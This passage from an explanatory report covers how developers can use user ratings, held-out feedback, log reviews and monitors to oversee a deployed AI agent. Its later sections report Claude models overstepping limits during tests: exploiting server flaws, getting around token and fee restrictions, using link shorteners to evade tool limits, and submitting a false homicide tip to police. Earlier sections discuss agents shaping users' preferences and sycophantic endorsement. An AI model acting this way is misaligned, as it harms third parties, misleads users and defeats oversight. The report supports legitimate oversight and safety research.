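| New information | The rating changes when the parent sees a particular fact, and other parents react to it in the same way | The agent may have chosen which facts to show |
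| Different use of the scale | The parent also gives a lower rating to an invented order that was equally bad in February, such as one with half the items missing | The parent may remember the earlier answer and repeat it |
| Influence by the agent | Families randomly assigned to an agent that makes no recommendations change less | The comparison shows that the agent caused a change, but not whether the change was bad |

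A random comparison is the most useful test of whether the agent is changing people's preferences. Suppose 500 families are randomly assigned to receive recommendations and another 500 to receive only order confirmations. Over six months, the share that prefers more expensive brands rises from 20% to 45% in the first group and from 20% to 30% in the second. About 10 points of the first group's rise would have happened anyway, and the recommendations caused the other 15. This is an average, so the developer couldn't tell whether the agent had changed a particular parent's preferences.

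The causes can also overlap, because an agent can influence people by giving them information. A parent who switches bread after the agent mentions the bread's salt content has changed for a good reason. Without a comparison group, even a clear trend can have several explanations, as with the falling trust ratings in BITE.

### Following a preference as it moves

Whatever caused the drift, an agent that learns equally from every report since February will be slow to adjust to it. Standard training treats the old and new preferences as one noisy preference. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) proposes non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which gives recent reports more weight.

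They start by adding time to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The same answer can now have one score in February and another in August. To estimate the current scores, NS-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss for each pair of answers, but multiplies it by

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present time step, t is the step when the person gave the report, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest reports have a weight of one. With γ = 0.95, reports 14 steps older count about half as much. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

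Discounting old reports makes the estimate more current but noisier. Suppose the developer asks ten randomly chosen households each week whether they want the cheapest brand, and support falls steadily from 80% to 50% over 30 weeks. The table shows the developer's average estimate of support in the final week. Sampling error is the standard error in percentage points, and the last column combines it with the error from using outdated reports.

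| Reports used | Estimated support | Sampling error | Typical distance from the true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 weeks, equally | 65% | 2.7 | 15 |
| Last 15 weeks | 57% | 4.0 | 8 |
| Last six weeks | 53% | 6.4 | 7 |
| Last two weeks | 51% | 11.2 | 11 |
| All 30 weeks, with weights falling 20% a week | 54% | 5.3 | 7 |

Using all 300 reports gives a precise estimate of average support over the whole period, which differs from current support. Using only the last six weeks gives an estimate much closer to current support, but with more than twice the sampling error. Using only the last two weeks makes the estimate worse again, because 20 answers are too few. If support had stayed constant, using all the reports would have been best, so the right window depends on how fast people's opinions are changing, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

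Son and colleagues find the same trade-off in theory. They split the error into a *learning* part, which comes from limited data, and a *tracking* part, which comes from drift. For a simple class of models, they prove a limit on the total loss when

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is the most the preferences could have moved over T steps and d is the number of parameters in the model. Four times as much possible drift means discounting old data twice as fast. The limit shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of reports, while methods for fixed preferences can achieve the square root. Halving it therefore takes about 16 times as much data instead of four times.

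They then trained Llama 2 7B on data with simulated preference drift over 100 time steps. In one test, the preferences moved gradually from those of survey respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO identified the currently preferred answer in more than 60% of cases, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt didn't help much.

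In another test, the labels switched suddenly from one reward model's preferences to another's. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20% when the switch was recent and reversed most of the preferences. It had no clear advantage when the two reward models disagreed on 70% or fewer of the pairs, and it did no worse than ordinary DPO when nothing changed. This is good evidence that the weighting works when preferences change drastically, but none of the drift came from real people changing their minds.

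A household app should also discount reports about taste much faster than reports about how the world works. If every report lost 20% of its remaining weight each week, the family's report about its missed connection would have less than a hundred-thousandth of its original weight a year later, although the airport might be just as crowded.

A more serious problem is that NS-DPO doesn't account for why preferences changed. If the agent's recommendations persuaded families to want more expensive brands, giving recent reports more weight trains the agent to treat those recommendations as having been correct.

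### A model of preferences that an agent can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a way to describe this problem precisely. They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible states of the world, the agent's possible actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and one fixed reward function. Their version, the *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two things change:

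- The agent's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ.
- The reward for an action depends on θ, so the same action can be good by one standard and bad by another.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and by his original standard each exposure is worth −100. But one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standard each further exposure is worth +100. If the system adds up Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment, three exposures earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any plan longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step.

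Carroll and colleagues call this situation *normatively ambiguous*, because no strategy is best by both of Bob's standards. More data about Bob wouldn't settle this, since the system already knows both standards exactly. The numbers don't settle it either, because they would be the same for a tutor whose pupil hates maths at first and later loves it, and most people would approve of that tutor.

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline how a person's standards would change if the system did nothing. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every strategy that maximises it makes the person's standards change differently from this baseline. The families who receive only order confirmations are a rough real-world version of the baseline.

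Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon reliably removes an agent's incentive to influence people. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for influence that greatly lowers the agent's reward at first. But clickbait brings reward immediately and annoys people later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases where a person's change is permanent, a long enough horizon always makes it worthwhile for the agent to cause the change if the person's average reward afterwards would be higher.

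### Whose standard should count

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are clear, and the assistant has to disobey one of them.

The argument for following the earlier Alice's preferences is that people make such requests because they expect their resolve to weaken. An agent held to her original standard also gains nothing directly by making her easier to please. But this standard can trap people. A therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of someone with unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging those patterns after the person began to doubt them.

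Acting on people's original preferences can also make them miserable. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that kept acting on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The later Alice knows more because she has tried the diet. But as with delayed ratings, the agent has had time to influence her before she judges. If it could earn a good final rating by soothing Alice's worries about her health, it would have little reason to help her with the diet. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to this objective, since people judge an answer after reading it and the answer can influence their judgement. Asking Alice for her opinion at every moment and adding up the answers has a similar flaw, as Bob's case shows.

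A third option is to follow the judgement Alice would reach with good information, time to think and no pressure. This would respect her change of mind if she had learned that the diet was bad for her, and disregard it if she was just tired and hungry. Of the three options, this comes closest to what a good friend would try to do. But nobody can observe that judgement, so someone has to decide what it would be, and a developer could easily mistake its own views for hers. Even if the developer chooses the right standard, an agent pursuing it may still change Alice into someone who no longer shares it.

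Other proposals try to prevent the agent from influencing the standards it uses. The agent could use the standards that Alice would have developed without it, or maximise her satisfaction only in ways that leave that development unchanged. With either option, the agent gives up on helping her change for the better, and the second may leave almost nothing that the agent is allowed to do.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence only when every version of the person would prefer it to having no system at all. The figures below are invented values for three actions the household agent could take.

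| The agent's behaviour | Value by the parent's February standard | Value by the parent's August standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sends only order confirmations | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the same products in a cheaper shop | 2 | 1 |
| Recommends dearer brands | −2 | 3 |

An agent that followed the August parent's preferences would recommend more expensive brands. The proposed rule would forbid this because it would leave the February parent worse off, but the agent could still switch shops. The rule's caution makes it worth taking seriously for an agent that spends a family's money. In many cases, though, some possible version of the person would object to every useful action, as in Bob's example, where the rule only permits doing nothing.

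Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits bad influence or is too restrictive in at least some cases. Their examples are tiny and assume perfect knowledge of the person, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

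The household agent could avoid some of the difficulty with requests like Alice's by asking in advance. When a parent tells it not to buy crisps, it could ask whether to refuse a later request for them, give a reminder or wait a day. The parent would then have set the terms and would know about them when making the later request.

### How AI changes people's judgement

Carroll and colleagues' argument matters in practice only if AI systems change how people judge things. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

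Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier. For each group of faces, they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad".

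People who did the same task with other people's answers showed no significant change. They also switched their answers in only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those working with the AI. Part of the difference came from whether the answers were labeled as a person's or an AI's. The share of "more sad" answers in the last block was 55% both when Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as a person's and when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

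The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its own bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random apart from the same bias, its output was always "more sad" because that was the best guess available. A household agent could exaggerate a small majority preference in the same way. If 53% of families prefer one brand and the agent can't tell which families they are, always buying that brand will satisfy the most families, and every family will get used to it.

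AI can improve judgement too. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, working in turn with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm. The average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate algorithm. Their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 with the biased one, which overestimated by about 25 points. The two algorithms influenced people by about the same amount, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking a parent "Has the agent changed what you want?" may therefore miss a biased agent's influence, which is the most important kind to detect.

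These results are strong evidence that people absorb an AI's bias with repeated exposure. But the experiments tested quick judgements about faces and dots, on which people had no settled opinion. In the face experiment, Glickman and Sharot also didn't retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so that experiment covers only one pass through the feedback loop.

Cheng and colleagues studied judgements that people care about more. Besides the live conversations described earlier, they ran an experiment in which 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being one of the people in it. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the forum. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves about two points higher (62%) on a seven-point scale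 of how right they were, and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

In the live conversations, the first difference was about half as large. Controlling for people's personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the results, so the effect doesn't seem to be confined to gullible users. One possible reason for the effect is that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

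Ordinary chatbots often give this kind of endorsement. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from the same forum, all by writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people and again find that a single conversation can make people less willing to take responsibility.

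The experiments compared one kind of chatbot with another, so they don't show how far either moved people from the opinion they would have held without it. But people who had just become more certain that they were right also gave the chatbot higher ratings, which shows why the later self is an unreliable judge.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported a search for similar effects in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

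One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves.

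They then applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or down. The table combines the two samples. Its frequencies for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation might distort | Example | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual distortion |
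|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user is under surveillance | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Claude calls a partner "toxic" and says to leave | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Claude writes a breakup message, which the user sends | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software. People usually asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer, rather than resisting pressure from it.

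The last column matters most for anyone who plans to rely on self-reports. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They could see that something had gone wrong, and approval was lower in such conversations. Users who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, and they still approved of the conversations that had encouraged it. Waiting longer before asking them wouldn't help unless something in the meantime changed their minds.

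The fall in ratings is partly a result of the method. Sharma and colleagues often identified actual distortion of values and actions from expressions of regret, and people who express regret in a conversation are less likely to give it a thumbs up. The finding about false beliefs doesn't have this problem.

The preference model in the test described earlier didn't favour disempowering replies much, but it did little to discourage them either. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues used a selector that avoided disempowering replies whenever it could, which showed that better replies were often available.

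The test depended on an automated grader that drew some fine distinctions. In one example, an overwhelmed user asked the AI to "just decide for me". Two possible replies proposed the same plan, which was to stop working, eat something and then return to the report. The grader counted one as disempowering because it gave orders, and accepted the other because it left the decision to the user. The preference model gave a higher score to the reply that gave orders, and the user might reasonably have preferred it too.

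The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and non-response bias may affect the ratings. A thumbs up applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected changes in the models, in the users or in who chose to leave ratings. Above all, they analysed each conversation separately and could not follow one person over several months, so the study can't measure preference drift directly.

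### Checking in with the person

Sharma and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that AI assistants could periodically check in with users and help them reflect, much as people do in relationships. They didn't test this. Check-ins could reach people who regret something the AI helped them do but never return to the conversation to say so. They would be less useful for people with false beliefs, who would probably report that everything was fine. Anthropic adds that its current safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, and that studying users over time could help it respond to sustained patterns.

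Every three months, the household app could ask the parent to compare their earlier and later choices: "In February, you asked for the cheapest brands. Since then, you have accepted 31 recommendations for more expensive ones, at a cost of €84. Is this a change you wanted?" The parent might be glad to have found better coffee, or might not have noticed the cost. Asking the parent to choose from a list of products without recommendations would also show whether the new preference lasts when the agent isn't promoting it.

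A parent whom the agent has thoroughly persuaded would answer yes and choose the more expensive brands anyway. To find out how often that happens, the developer would still need a comparison with the families who never received recommendations.

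## Using reports to check an agent without training on them

A developer can check an agent by comparing the answers of families who received recommendations with the answers of families who didn't, but only if it hasn't trained the agent to raise those answers. Answers kept out of training serve as an oversight signal.

The developer could randomly pick 200 of its 1,000 households before any of them answer, and keep those households' answers out of all training. Picking whole households is safer than picking individual answers because one parent's answers tend to resemble each other, so if some went into training, the rest would no longer be an independent check.

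When a parent in this held-out group types "We drink oat milk now", the agent should still save it in the family's own profile. Otherwise, these families would get worse service than everyone else. But the note shouldn't go into the shared model's training data.

### Why training weakens the check

A rating depends partly on the quality of the service, but also on things like luck and how cheerful the agent's messages were, so a developer who selects for high ratings selects for those things as well as for quality.

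Suppose the developer tries 20 equally good versions of the agent, and 5% of each version's actions are unwelcome. The developer collects 400 answers about each version and keeps the one with the fewest complaints. By chance, the chosen version's complaint rate will be about 3% on average. If the developer then asks 400 new families about it, the rate will return to about 5%. Training on ratings is a more thorough search of the same kind, because it adjusts the agent many times in whatever direction raises the score.

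Held-out answers expose this kind of error because luck doesn't carry over to new families. They are much less useful against a bias that all families share. If the agent has learned from 800 households that flattery raises ratings, the other 200 will probably like flattery too, just as users in an A/B test seemed to like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. So the held-out families should also answer a question whose answers aren't used as a reward in training. If the agent trains on immediate ratings, the app could ask the held-out families after the trip whether they would have chosen a different flight.

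Held-out answers also become a less reliable check each time the developer uses them to reject a version, because the surviving versions are partly selected for doing well with those 200 families. Replacing some of the families every few months would help.

### Comparing versions and acting on the result

Suppose the developer releases a new version in December and complaints rise. The new version may be worse, or Christmas may have delayed deliveries. The developer can tell these apart by randomly giving half the held-out families the new version while the rest keep the old one, and comparing their answers over the same weeks.

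The developer should also decide in advance what each result will lead to. People who have spent months on a release can usually find a reason to discount bad news about it, especially if other measures look good. A simple plan might look like this:

| Result | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| The new version gets more complaints than chance would explain | Stop giving it to more families, and have a reviewer read the logs |
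| One family credibly reports a purchase it never authorised | Suspend purchases for that family and investigate within a day |
| The reviewer confirms the same serious fault in two homes | Return every family to the old version |

Only the first row needs statistics. For a serious fault, one confirmed case may be enough, and waiting for a statistically significant result would mean more families lose money.

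### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose the app asks whether an action was unwelcome, and the true share of "yes" answers rises from 5% under the old version to 6% under the new one. The number of answers needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, which means that two equally good versions would appear to differ in only 5% of tests. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is

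n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

The table applies the same formula to larger rises. The calculations assume that 100 held-out families have each version and receive one question a week. They use the earlier compliance rates for students who received money (76.7%) or only course credit (32.8%).

| Rise in unwelcome actions | Answers per version | Weeks at 76.7% | Weeks at 32.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
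| 5% to 6% | 8,150 | 106 | 248 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 29 | 67 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 6 | 13 |

A service of this size could detect a doubling of unwelcome actions within a few months, but it would need at least two years to detect a rise of one percentage point. By then, the developer would have replaced both versions. A company with a million households could detect the same one-point rise in a week.

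Even these figures are optimistic, because they are correct only if every answer is independent. If each family gives 20 answers and the correlation between answers from the same family is 0.1, the developer needs about 2.9 times as many answers (1 + 19 × 0.1). Frequent checking also increases the risk of false alarms. A developer who tests each week's answers separately at a 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks, so a plan that triggers a rollback needs a stricter threshold.

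### Getting more from a few ratings

Predicting the ratings that people didn't give also speeds up a comparison. Christakopoulou and colleagues used such predictions as a reward, while *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) used them only to compare versions of an agent. Its method, PULSE, is the closest published example of using user ratings to check a deployed agent at scale.

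One study covered more than 36,000 sessions in which 15,000 users worked with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent finished a request, the chat window invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and gave an average of 4.07 stars.

Chen and colleagues then trained a model to predict the rating from 15 features of a session. Some describe the user, such as the tone and number of messages. Others describe possible faults, such as too little testing, or signs of progress, such as whether the agent pushed code to the project's shared repository. The final step combines real and predicted ratings:

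estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

λ is larger when the predictions are more accurate. Suppose 200 rated sessions average 4.0 stars. The model predicts an average of 3.9 for those sessions and 3.7 for 4,000 unrated ones, which suggests the unrated sessions went slightly worse. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4.0 + 0.5 × (3.7 − 3.9) = 3.9. If the model predicts half a star too low for every session, the estimate stays the same because the error cancels out in the subtraction.

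In each test, the platform randomly assigned new conversations to one of two versions for two to three weeks. The table shows the change in satisfaction, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, chance could explain the difference.

| Change to the agent | Ratings only | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced by Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
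| Claude Sonnet 4 replaced by GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Changing when the agent summarises older messages | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

Adding predictions narrowed the intervals by about 40% on average, as much as collecting 2.8 times as many ratings would. This is surprisingly large, because the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with users' ratings on sessions it had not trained on. With 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, a correlation of 0.29 should narrow an interval by about 4%, and a 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. The model may have fitted the sessions in these tests unusually well. It may also have trained on some of them, in which case the intervals are too narrow.

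The safest finding is therefore that users were less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, because the ratings alone support it. The results for showing a plan and for the older Claude model depend on the predictions.

The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. When Chen and colleagues compared the two on all 15 features, the only moderate difference was that people who left ratings had sent more messages. This is reassuring about visible behaviour, but non-response bias could remain if, among people with similar sessions, those who were pleased were more likely to answer.

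User ratings provided information that standard tests did not. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching task types. Some of those comparisons used as few as 35 ratings, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, low ratings seemed to reflect real problems. When the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions, they found repeated errors, such as failed tests and missing software, and users who grew more frustrated as they tried to recover.

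The GPT-5 test also shows why a developer shouldn't just count complaints. Users' messages contained signs that the agent had misunderstood them in 18% of rated GPT-5 sessions and 28% of rated Claude sessions, which makes GPT-5 look better. But GPT-5 users also sent about 30% fewer messages, and the agent pushed code in 45% of their sessions, compared with 61% for Claude. Chen and colleagues suggest that people were giving up earlier, which would also reduce the number of complaints.

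The users gave these ratings as soon as the agent stopped work, and most contributed only one session. The study therefore shows how to compare versions with sparse immediate ratings, but it can't show whether either agent's code caused problems a month later.

### Rare harms

A comparison of averages will almost never catch a harm that happens once in 10,000 sessions. Suppose 1% of the people harmed report it. The number of reports per session is then

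1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

After a million sessions, about 100 people have suffered the harm, and the developer can expect one report. A million sessions would take about 2.7 years if each of the 1,000 households used the agent once a day. To have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, the developer would have to wait for three million sessions, by which time about 300 harms would have occurred.

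Asking about random sessions wouldn't solve this, because even the 8,150 answers needed for the earlier comparison would include, on average, fewer than one session in which the harm occurred. If one session in 1,000 leads to some other complaint, a report of the harm would arrive among about 1,000 complaints about problems such as late deliveries and bruised bananas. A separate button for serious problems, as Frik and colleagues recommend, would make that report easier to find.

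Software that reads every log has a better chance of finding harms. Suppose it catches half of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions. Per million sessions, it would find 50 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, a person could check all the flagged sessions in about 88 hours, which is manageable for 50 times as many cases.

### What users cannot report

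Both calculations assume that the person answering knows about the harm. A parent can't report that the agent opened an account in the family's name if there was no receipt or message about it. Showing people more of the agent's record helps them find some hidden faults, but few parents will read a log of 300 actions.

Other harms fall on people the developer never asks. Suppose the household agent reserves tables at three restaurants for Saturday so that the family can decide on the day, then lets two of them lapse. The family gets the table it wanted and gives the agent five out of five. The two restaurants lose money, but the app doesn't collect their feedback. More ratings from families would confirm that families like the service without revealing the restaurants' losses.

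Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of this kind. In October 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a webpage-fetching tool.

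Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases, including one in which a researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model found an access token in a state agency's online dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the fee. A user who only wanted the statistics might well have rated that session highly, since the agency lost out and the user didn't.

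Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Users' ratings are a poor check on persistence and risky to train on, because the user sees a finished task while the shortcut harms someone else.

### The false police tip

In the best-known case, which involved no user, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It used the page's tip form to claim that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty.

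ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October (8 October in Anthropic's own account). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

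Nobody outside Anthropic could have reported that Claude had submitted a false tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic contacted them, and had not known about it before. So a complaints line for affected organisations would have received no call. Even an officer who had read the tip could not have known that it came from an AI system or whom to contact about it.

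Software that checked the model's actions only against a list of prohibitions might also have missed the tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Catching the tip required a person or another model to read the action and recognise that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong.

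### Reading the logs

A log review can find problems that nobody reported, but only in the logs it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed some other transcripts that involved internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

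It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each, so a search on this scale has to rely on software. Such a search can miss problems that neither the reviewing model nor the model it reviews recognizes.

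The fourth incident also supports outside audits. The first search went wrong in the choice of where to look, and a team is unlikely to spot that kind of error by repeating its own search. Preparing the records for another organisation exposed it.

Logs show harm only after it has happened, so the developer needs a monitor that can block irreversible actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors its tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that by the time Anthropic made its October disclosures, it had also built tools that blocked every case it described, and had turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring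 worked. Blocking those cases is a minimum requirement, because the developers already knew what they looked like.

### Matching the check to the job

For the household agent, the choice of check depends on who can notice a fault and whether anyone can reverse it in time.

| Fault | Who could notice it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Buys bread the family dislikes | The family, the same day | Held-out reports |
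| Books connections that are too tight | The family, months later | Delayed reports, with flight records |
| Opens an account without telling anyone | Nobody, unless they read the log | Action log and automated monitoring |
| Sends the family's passport details to a fake travel site | Perhaps the family, but too late | A monitor that blocks the action until a parent approves it |
| Lets restaurant reservations lapse | The restaurants | A contact channel for outsiders |
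| Gets around a website's payment page | Possibly nobody | Outside audits of a random sample of logs |

The channel for outsiders works only if they can trace an action to the agent. Each reservation could include a note that an AI agent made it, the name of the company behind the agent, a reference number, and a contact address. The restaurant could then report the problem in a minute, and the developer could find the action in the log. Self-reports have an advantage in the first two rows because the developer can't learn from a log that a family dislikes the bread.

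### What law and guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. According to Frik and colleagues, this means having a system for gathering, recording and analysing relevant data for as long as the AI system is in use. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that orders groceries would probably not be covered. Under the version adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so providers should check the current timetable for their kind of system.

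The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, with a companion profile for generative AI. In the framework, NIST treats risk management as continuing throughout a system's life. It asks organisations to plan for monitoring after release and to give users and affected communities a way to report problems.

Neither document tells a developer what to ask people or how many answers to collect. Frik and colleagues found no official standard for designing feedback tools, and they argue that users' reports can fill the gaps between audits, which are too slow and expensive to run continuously. That is reasonable for faults users can see, but a provider that monitored only its users' ratings would have no data on the restaurants. NIST's mention of affected communities is a good reason to let them use the complaint form too.
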